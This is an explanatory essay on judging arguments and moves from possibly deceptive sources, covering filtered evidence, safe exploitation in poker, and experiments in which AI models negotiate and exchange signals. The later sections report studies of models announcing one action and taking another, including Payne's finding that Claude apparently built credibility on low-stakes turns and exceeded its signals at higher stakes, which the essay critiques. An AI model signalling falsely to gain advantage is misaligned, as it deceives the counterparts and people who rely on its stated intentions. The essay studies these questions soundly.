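An argument is also a move, and its maker chooses what to put in and what to leave out. In his essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that listeners should take this selection into account. Suppose a coin favours either heads or tails by two to one, and both are equally likely. An advocate who wants people to believe that it favours heads tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the third, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. What this shows depends on how the advocate chose the tosses:

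| How the advocate chose | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked three tosses before seeing any results | 89% |
| Would report three heads whenever there were at least three | 59% |
| Reported every head there was | 6% |

If the advocate had tossed the coin 100 times, they would almost certainly have had three heads to report whichever way the coin leaned. In the middle row, the report would then leave the probability at 50 percent. A far better arguer is like someone with more tosses to choose from. If they could make a convincing case for a claim whether or not it was true, then their making one is no evidence for it.

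In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes reading the books of Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around near-collisions between planets. He found the books convincing, then found the critics' rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to those rebuttals. Since he couldn't tell true arguments from false ones in this field, he decided to stop letting them sway him and to keep the conventional view.

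The obvious objection is that this policy also blocks true arguments. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a dam is about to burst. A resident loses 5 by leaving town and 200 by being there when the dam bursts. With no further information, the resident should stay. An honest engineer would make a convincing case for leaving whenever the dam was about to burst, and would mistakenly do so in 1 percent of other cases. A property speculator who wants people to sell would make an equally convincing case every time.

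If 80 percent of the people who might speak up are honest, the resident will hear a convincing warning in about 216 cases out of 1,000, and the dam will burst in only 10 of them. Leaving after every convincing warning still costs less in total, 1,080 compared with 2,000 for staying put. If only half are honest, leaving every time costs about 2,550, so the resident should ignore the warnings. Leaving costs less than staying only if more than about 61 percent are honest. The resident can't tell who is honest by how convincing the argument sounds, because both kinds of speaker are equally good at arguing, but can still ask what each speaker would gain or check the dam for cracks.

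A listener who discounts an argument should return to their earlier belief rather than conclude the opposite. An arguer who knows that a listener always believes the opposite of what they hear can mislead them by arguing for the truth, much as Kongming did with his campfires.

### Taught and then exploited

Researchers who build poker programs have looked for a middle course between trusting what an opponent's play seems to show and ignoring it. An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees the maximin value, but it gains little from an opponent's mistakes. A program that adapts to its opponent can win more, but the opponent can play in a certain way for a while, wait for the program to adapt, and then exploit the adaptation. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) call this the get-taught-and-exploited problem in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information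 Games*.

Matching pennies shows how little an adversary can lose by this teaching. Two players choose heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if they match and loses 1 if they don't. If the first player chooses at random, both break even on average, whatever the second does. The second player can therefore choose heads 60 percent of the time for 100 rounds without expecting to lose anything. If the first player then switches to heads every time, expecting to win 0.2 a round, the second can switch to tails and win 1 a round.

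*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) uses this game to illustrate hedging, in which a player mixes the best response to its belief with the safe strategy. If the first player moves a tenth of the way from the safe strategy to the best response, by choosing heads 55 percent of the time, it wins 0.02 a round if its belief is right and loses at most 0.1 if it is wrong. Hedging reduces the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion.

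In poker, hedging offers a much better trade-off between exploiting the expected opponent and limiting the worst-case loss. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, assume that the opponent follows the program's model with some fixed probability, such as 75 percent, and otherwise plays whatever would hurt the program most. The program's equilibrium strategy in this altered game is called a "restricted Nash response". They prove that no other strategy with the same worst-case loss wins more against the modelled opponent.

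They tested this in two-player limit Texas hold'em, using strategies designed to beat a weak program called A60. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750:

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against eight programs | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −142 | −701 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | 78 | −45 |
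| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 56 | 0 |

The best response wins by far the most against A60 but loses to all seven of the other programs. The restricted response wins a little over a quarter as much against A60, which is still six times what near-equilibrium play wins, and it has the best average of the three. Johanson and colleagues chose its settings so that it could lose at most about 100 per hand in the simplified poker they used for the calculation. Its worst-case loss may be larger in the full game.

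Restricted responses are also less affected by small errors in the model. Two of the programs were nearly identical, but playing the best response to one against the other won about 30 percent less than playing the best response to the actual opponent. With restricted responses, the difference was only about 5 percent. In another test, a player switched between four counter-strategies according to how well each was doing. Against two unfamiliar programs, the player won more than near-equilibrium play when the four were restricted responses, but did badly when they were best responses.

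None of these opponents was trying to mislead anyone, and the models typically came from 5 million hands of observed play. The tests therefore show what happens when a model is wrong by accident. If an opponent deliberately teaches the program a false model, the program's only protection is the limit on its worst-case loss.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm explain why a player that gambles only with its winnings is still not completely safe. Suppose a player has won \$50 in the first 50 rounds of a fair game and then risks up to \$1 a round in the other 50. The opponent may have played perfectly and had bad luck. Against that opponent, the player would break even on average in the first half and could lose in the second. Ganzfried and Sandholm concluded in 2011 that nobody could exploit an opponent while still guaranteeing the maximin value.

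Four years later, the same two researchers proved themselves wrong. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain that the solution is to count only "gifts", the amounts an opponent gives away by making moves that are bad against equilibrium play. In a simple game where the opponent's moves are visible, the player can keep a running total $k$ of these gifts:

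$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u(\sigma_t,a_t)-v$$

Here $v$ is the maximin value per round, and $u(\sigma_t,a_t)$ is what the player's strategy $\sigma_t$ earns on average against the opponent's move $a_t$. The player may depart from equilibrium only if its worst-case average loss from doing so is at most $k$.

One example is rock-paper-scissors for \$1 a round, with an extra move that lets the opponent forfeit. If a player choosing at random wins with rock against scissors, this adds nothing to $k$, because random play breaks even on average against scissors. A forfeit adds 1, because the player gets \$1 whatever they chose. After one forfeit, a player who thinks the opponent favors scissors can try rock. If the opponent has set a trap and plays paper, the player loses the \$1 from the forfeit and goes back to choosing at random.

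The opponent can still teach the player a false model, but doing so can win back only money it has already given up. Like the approachability method's guarantee, this one holds however well the opponent predicts the player, as long as the player knows the rules and payoffs and can keep its random choices secret. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, without forfeits, no move is bad against random play, so the opponent never gives a gift and the rule never lets the player exploit anything.

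In poker, how much an opponent gives away by a mistake also depends on hidden cards. Jeary and Turrini describe a method for games in which both players show their cards at the end of a hand. The player assumes that the opponent would have played perfectly with every other hand it might have held, so the player doesn't count mistakes that the opponent may not make.

This method originally needed an exact equilibrium, which nobody can calculate for large versions of poker. Jeary and Turrini instead measure gifts against the worst result the player's ordinary strategy could get. If that strategy could lose 20 a hand on average against a perfect opponent, the adaptive version guarantees only that it will lose no more than that. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) also argues that perfect safety is too strict, since a player's strategy may be exploitable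 even when the player isn't trying to exploit anyone. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), a program uses its opponent's habits to propose new strategies, but calculates how much each could lose in the full game before deciding when to use it.

*Want to Win in Theory, or in Real Life?*, an article on the poker professional Phil Galfond's website, gives human players a simpler rule, which is to exploit weaker opponents ruthlessly and play defensively against stronger ones. To follow it, players must know who is stronger, and a good hustler will try to hide their strength.

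### The price of caution

In a zero-sum game, a player gives up nothing by playing maximin against a perfect opponent, because that opponent would never let it get more. Against weaker opponents, it gives up the extra it could have won, such as the 2,170 that A60 would have lost. If both sides could gain from working together, maximin play can give up a lot even when the other side never makes a mistake.

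Suppose a player can invest in one of two projects or in neither. One project is good and the other is bad, and only an adviser knows which. The adviser may be a friend, who shares the player's interests, or a rival, who gains whatever the player loses:

| Outcome | Player | Friend | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good project | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| Bad project | −8 | −8 | 8 |
| No project | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A player who picks a project at random loses 1 on average, so the most the player can guarantee is 0, by staying out. If the adviser is certainly a rival, the player loses nothing by staying out, because a rival would never give advice that the player could profit from. But if the adviser is a friend, staying out makes the player and the friend each miss a gain of 6. If 80 percent of advisers are friends and rivals always recommend the bad project, a player who follows the advice gains 3.2 on average.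 Staying out is better only if fewer than about 57 percent are friends.

Refusing permanently, as Alon and colleagues' receiver does when it suspects deception, would also give up this gain in every future round. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini propose a compromise for games like this, where the players' interests may partly overlap. Their method uses the player's stated confidence in its prediction of the other side and its stated risk tolerance to choose a strategy between trusting the prediction and protecting against the worst case.

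If the player and the adviser will meet repeatedly and projects can be any size, the player can also adapt the poker rule. Suppose the player is willing to lose 0.8 in total. It follows the adviser's first recommendation at a tenth of full size, where a bad project would lose 0.8. If the project succeeds, the player gains 0.6 and can now risk 1.4, so the next project can be 17.5 percent of full size. If the adviser is a friend, the sixth project can be full size. The player earns about 18 from the first six projects, compared with 36 if it had trusted the friend completely from the start. After that, it earns as much per project as a fully trusting player would.

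A rival could give good advice for several rounds and then recommend a bad project, like the enemy in Sobel's model. But a lie during any of the first five projects would wipe out exactly the player's earlier gains and the original 0.8, so the rival would gain 0.8 overall whether it lied in the first round or the fifth. If it waited until the projects were full size, the player would still be ahead after one lie.

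The player can use this rule without judging the adviser's character, but must know the most that each project could lose. A more capable rival might recommend a small project with a large hidden debt, or one whose losses appear only after the player has made several larger investments. Some decisions also can't be split into smaller ones, such as whether to trust a surgeon with an operation.

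## What do experiments with AI negotiators show?

Experimenters can pair a more capable AI model with a less capable one, which is easier than recruiting people who are reliably more capable than their other subjects. Since 2025, several groups have had language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, bargain with or threaten each other. The researchers decide what each side knows, can repeat the same deal many times, and can sometimes find out what a model believed about its opponent.

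A model may do badly in a negotiation experiment because it misreads its opponent. It may also read the opponent correctly but bargain badly, for example by conceding too fast, or make a plain error, such as paying more than its limit. Any of these can reduce its profit by the same amount, so profit alone doesn't show whether the model drew the wrong conclusions from its opponent's moves.

### A market run by AI agents

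Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 of the company's employees let its AI model Claude trade their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. An AI agent with a budget of \$100 then represented each person on the company's messaging platform, where it posted items, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000, and the employees exchanged the real goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

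Three other versions of the market ran at the same time for comparison. In the real market and one of these versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. For the same item, Opus sellers got \$2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid \$2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are large relative to the median price of \$12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The same owner's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for \$65 when Opus was selling and \$38 when Haiku was.

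Opus sellers charged Haiku buyers \$24.18 on average and Opus buyers \$18.63. The difference for the same item was \$2.45, so much of the \$5.55 gap probably arose because the two groups bought different items.

Before learning which model had represented them, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. But with a sample this small, at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test.

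Because people were assigned models at random, the experiment is good evidence that a more capable model gets better terms, at least among colleagues who had volunteered for a friendly market. The price comparisons are a little weaker, since they cover only the deals that agents chose to make. The experiment can't show whether Opus was better at reading its opponents, because nobody measured what the agents believed about each other. When Opus sold a lab-grown ruby, it asked for \$60, and competing buyers bid the price up to \$65. Haiku asked for \$40 for the same stone and came down to \$35. Opus may have got the better price simply because it started higher, which a seller can do without learning anything from a buyer's moves.

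### How large is the advantage?

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate the prices of real products. Only the seller was given the wholesale cost, and only the buyer was given the budget. More capable models generally did better in both roles, and within one family of models, the larger ones got better prices. The choice of seller affected the average discount more than the choice of buyer. Changing the seller altered it by up to 14.9 percentage points when the weakest model, GPT-3.5, was buying, while changing the buyer altered it by at most 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was selling.

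*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports wider gaps in a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five models. Each side had a secret price limit. OpenAI's o3 did best, taking 47 percent of the available gain as a buyer and 77 percent as a seller in the deals it made. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash took 24 percent as a buyer, and only 12 percent when buying from o3.

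As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its own minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then came down quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its offers faster than any other buyer. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as o3 discovering how much each buyer would pay, because a buyer who concedes quickly reveals a willingness to pay more. But a seller could get a similar result without any inference. If it asks every buyer for \$300 and comes down by \$20 a round until the buyer accepts, an impatient buyer might accept at \$260 and a patient one at \$180. The seller would then charge them different prices without forming a belief about either. The tournament recorded offers and profits, not beliefs, so its results are consistent with both explanations.

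Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared two models from the same company, GPT-5.2 and the less capable GPT-5-mini. The buyer knew whether demand for a product was high or low, while the seller thought both equally likely. The table gives the buyer's average share of the total gain:

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

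Buyers using the less capable model did about 3 points worse against GPT-5.2 and 10 points worse against GPT-5-mini. Sellers using it did 14 points worse against GPT-5.2 and 7 points worse against GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 earned an average of \$931 selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned \$680 selling to GPT-5.2.

Capability was a poor predictor of which side got the better deal when the models came from different companies. Qwen3-Max, the most capable of the Alibaba models in the study, kept only 27 percent of the gain when it sold to the top models from OpenAI and Google. The instructions mattered even more than the model. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini negotiated, the buyer's share ranged from about 26 to 67 percent depending on how costly the two sides were told delay would be. A poor deal is therefore weak evidence that the other side is more capable.

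Buyers in this study often revealed whether demand was high or low. Those who made the first offer asked for 78 units on average when demand was high and 42 when it was low, so a seller could usually have inferred the demand from that offer. Sellers who moved first missed a chance to learn it. In theory, they should have made an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, but they proposed about 60 units, the average of the two cases. Liang and Xu measured profits and classified the models' written reasoning, but they didn't measure the sellers' estimates of how likely each level of demand was.

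### Accepting a loss

All the models in Liang and Xu's study had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money. In the least capable group, 19.2 percent of negotiations still ended in a deal with an expected loss for one side, compared with 0.6 percent in the middle group and none in the most capable. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 36 percent. In most of these deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than the goods would bring in on average. The buyer already had all the information needed to calculate this, so the mistake didn't come from misreading the seller.

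A more capable opponent can make an AI negotiator accept losing deals more often. About a third of the negotiations that Bergemann and colleagues ran had no price that could suit both sides. When o3 was the buyer in these cases, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5 percent of the time. The averages across all five buyers were 2.3 and 1.9 percent. These sellers knew their own minimum price, so o3 didn't need to deceive them to get a sale below it. A simple program that rejected every price below the minimum would have prevented these losses, however capable the buyer was.

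### Knowing what the other side wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) measured negotiators' beliefs as well as their profits. They had two copies of the same model negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, one copy received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers then used an AI model to extract each copy's beliefs from its written reasoning.

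The informed agents soon described their opponents' priorities accurately, but this didn't help them. When only the seller had the list, its average result fell from 0.446 to 0.402, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal. The buyer's result rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The seller's loss is small enough that it could be due to chance. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return. Requiring the agents to write down something to give and something to ask for before each offer didn't make the deals more efficient. The final price followed the first price either side mentioned much more closely than it followed their preferences.

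Both sides used the same model, so this experiment didn't directly test the effect of a capability gap, but it showed that a poor bargainer can gain nothing from accurate beliefs.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, went further by putting 13 models against the same simulated opponent, which had a hidden price limit, urgency and attitude. Each model played 1,800 negotiations and reported its beliefs about the opponent in every round. The opponent followed fixed rules, so the researchers could calculate the correct posterior and approximately the best way to play. They then repeated negotiations with the model receiving the correct posterior, and again with it receiving the truth about the opponent. If $U$ is the average profit in each condition and $U^*$ is the profit from the calculated best play, the shortfall splits into parts:

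$$U^*-U_{\text{alone}}=\underbrace{(U_{\text{posterior}}-U_{\text{alone}})}_{\text{inference}}+\underbrace{(U_{\text{truth}}-U_{\text{posterior}})}_{\text{uncertainty}}+\underbrace{(U^*-U_{\text{truth}})}_{\text{bargaining skill}}$$

GPT-4o-mini still had 98 percent of its shortfall after it knew the truth, so its main problem was bargaining skill. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well as the calculated best play once it knew the truth, but having the correct posterior closed only 1 percent of its shortfall.

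A likely explanation for that 1 percent is that Opus 4.7 could use a definite fact about its opponent but not a set of probabilities. It is less likely that the model was already good at inference, because the frontier models' reported beliefs didn't become more accurate over ten rounds, and some became less accurate. If the first explanation is right, better inference would help Opus 4.7 little until it learned to act under uncertainty.

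Models with more accurate beliefs often didn't earn higher profits. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but took only 60 percent of the available gain, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least accurate and took 64 percent. GPT-4o-mini's beliefs were more accurate than Gemini's, yet it took just 19 percent, mainly because it failed to close almost half of the possible deals. It never accepted a loss, although it often had in Liang and Xu's experiment, where a buyer had to work out its expected profit from uncertain demand. Here a buyer only had to compare a price with its limit.

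Zhang and colleagues also compared opponents whose messages reflected their real attitude with opponents whose messages revealed little. All 13 models did worse with the more informative messages, by 1 to 6 percent of the available gain, even though the extra information should have helped them. Friendly messages led models to concede too much, and pressure also made them bargain badly. A more capable adversary could choose its tone to exploit the models, which the simulated opponent did not do.

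### Messages between models

Experiments with messages can separate what a model says from what it does. Two studies look at the models that send the messages. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* measures how often 18 models announce one action in a simple game and take another. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) compares models' advice with Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk equilibrium.

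*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) tests whether a model's choices depend on strings of numbers it receives from another model. In repeated games, choices depended on the messages in 29 of 69 testable cases for one kind of model-written message and 12 of 63 for another. With random noise, they did in 3 of 61, which is about what chance would produce. The model-written messages therefore influenced some receivers, but this doesn't show that the receivers interpreted them correctly.

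### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and an action that could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at once. The signals were close to cheap talk, since breaking one could harm only the model's reputation.

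The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw only descriptions, but Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 and counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points:

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the signal | 75.3% | 71.7% | 50.0% |
| Action went further | 9.9% | 17.8% | 24.2% |
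| Action stopped short | 14.8% | 10.5% | 25.8% |
| Average error when forecasting opponents | 97 points | 85 points | 149 points |
| Wins without a deadline | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 6 of 8 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 |

Payne didn't rank these models by general ability, and the winner changed with the type of game, so the results don't show what effect a capability gap has. All three companies have since released newer models.

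Claude did what it had announced far more often when the stakes were low. For actions below 200 points, which could go as far as moving nuclear weapons forward, it had announced a similar action 84 percent of the time. Between 200 and 500 points, 27 percent of its actions matched its announcements and 70 percent went further. Above 500 points, 40 percent matched and 60 percent went further. Opponents still rated its recent signals highly credible in 51 percent of assessments, compared with 52 percent for GPT-5.2. Payne concludes that Claude deliberately built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later, like the enemy in Sobel's model of credibility.

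The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Payne sorted the turns by the action Claude took, and any player whose signals are imprecise is more likely to exceed them when it takes a large action. Simulated accidents, which randomly made some nuclear actions more extreme, may also explain some of the gaps between signals and actions. Payne quotes a statement as Claude acknowledging the strategy, but in it Claude explains why it went further than it expected its opponent to go, not why it had announced a smaller action than it took.

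Payne doesn't report how often a modest signal came before a large action, which is what an opponent needs to know. But the figures imply that about three quarters of Claude's actions were below 200 points, so an opponent who believed every signal would have been right on most turns, but wrong on most of the turns when Claude took a large action.

Claude repeatedly took larger actions than it had announced, which GPT-5.2 put down to "poor self-calibration". Payne thinks GPT-5.2 wrongly assumed that Claude reasoned the same way as GPT-5.2. If so, GPT-5.2 mistook a clever move for a foolish one, as Battigalli's bully risks doing. But whether Claude did this deliberately or carelessly, GPT-5.2 should have expected larger actions than Claude announced. Instead, it underestimated its opponents by an average of 43 points over the whole tournament.

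The forecast errors in the table show how well each model predicted the opponents it faced, not how predictable each model was. The models made their forecasts before seeing that turn's signals, so the errors measure how well they learned from earlier turns. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the actual action 66 percent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 percent and Gemini's 51 percent.

Some of the worst forecasts came when GPT-5.2 faced a deadline. Its actions averaged 78 points in games without a deadline and 200 in games with one, though the scenarios also differed in other ways. In one game limited to 20 turns, it showed restraint for 18 turns. On turn 18, it threatened to use nuclear weapons but attacked only with conventional forces. Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of threatening stronger action than it took, and forecast another conventional attack. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 announced and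 ordered several nuclear strikes, which a simulated accident turned into all-out nuclear war.

Gemini accurately described GPT-5.2's past behaviour, but most of that behaviour came from turns when GPT-5.2 still had time to recover. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had deliberately built its reputation for restraint. Gemini could have made the same mistake against an opponent with no plan to deceive it, by overlooking how the approaching deadline changed what that opponent stood to gain.
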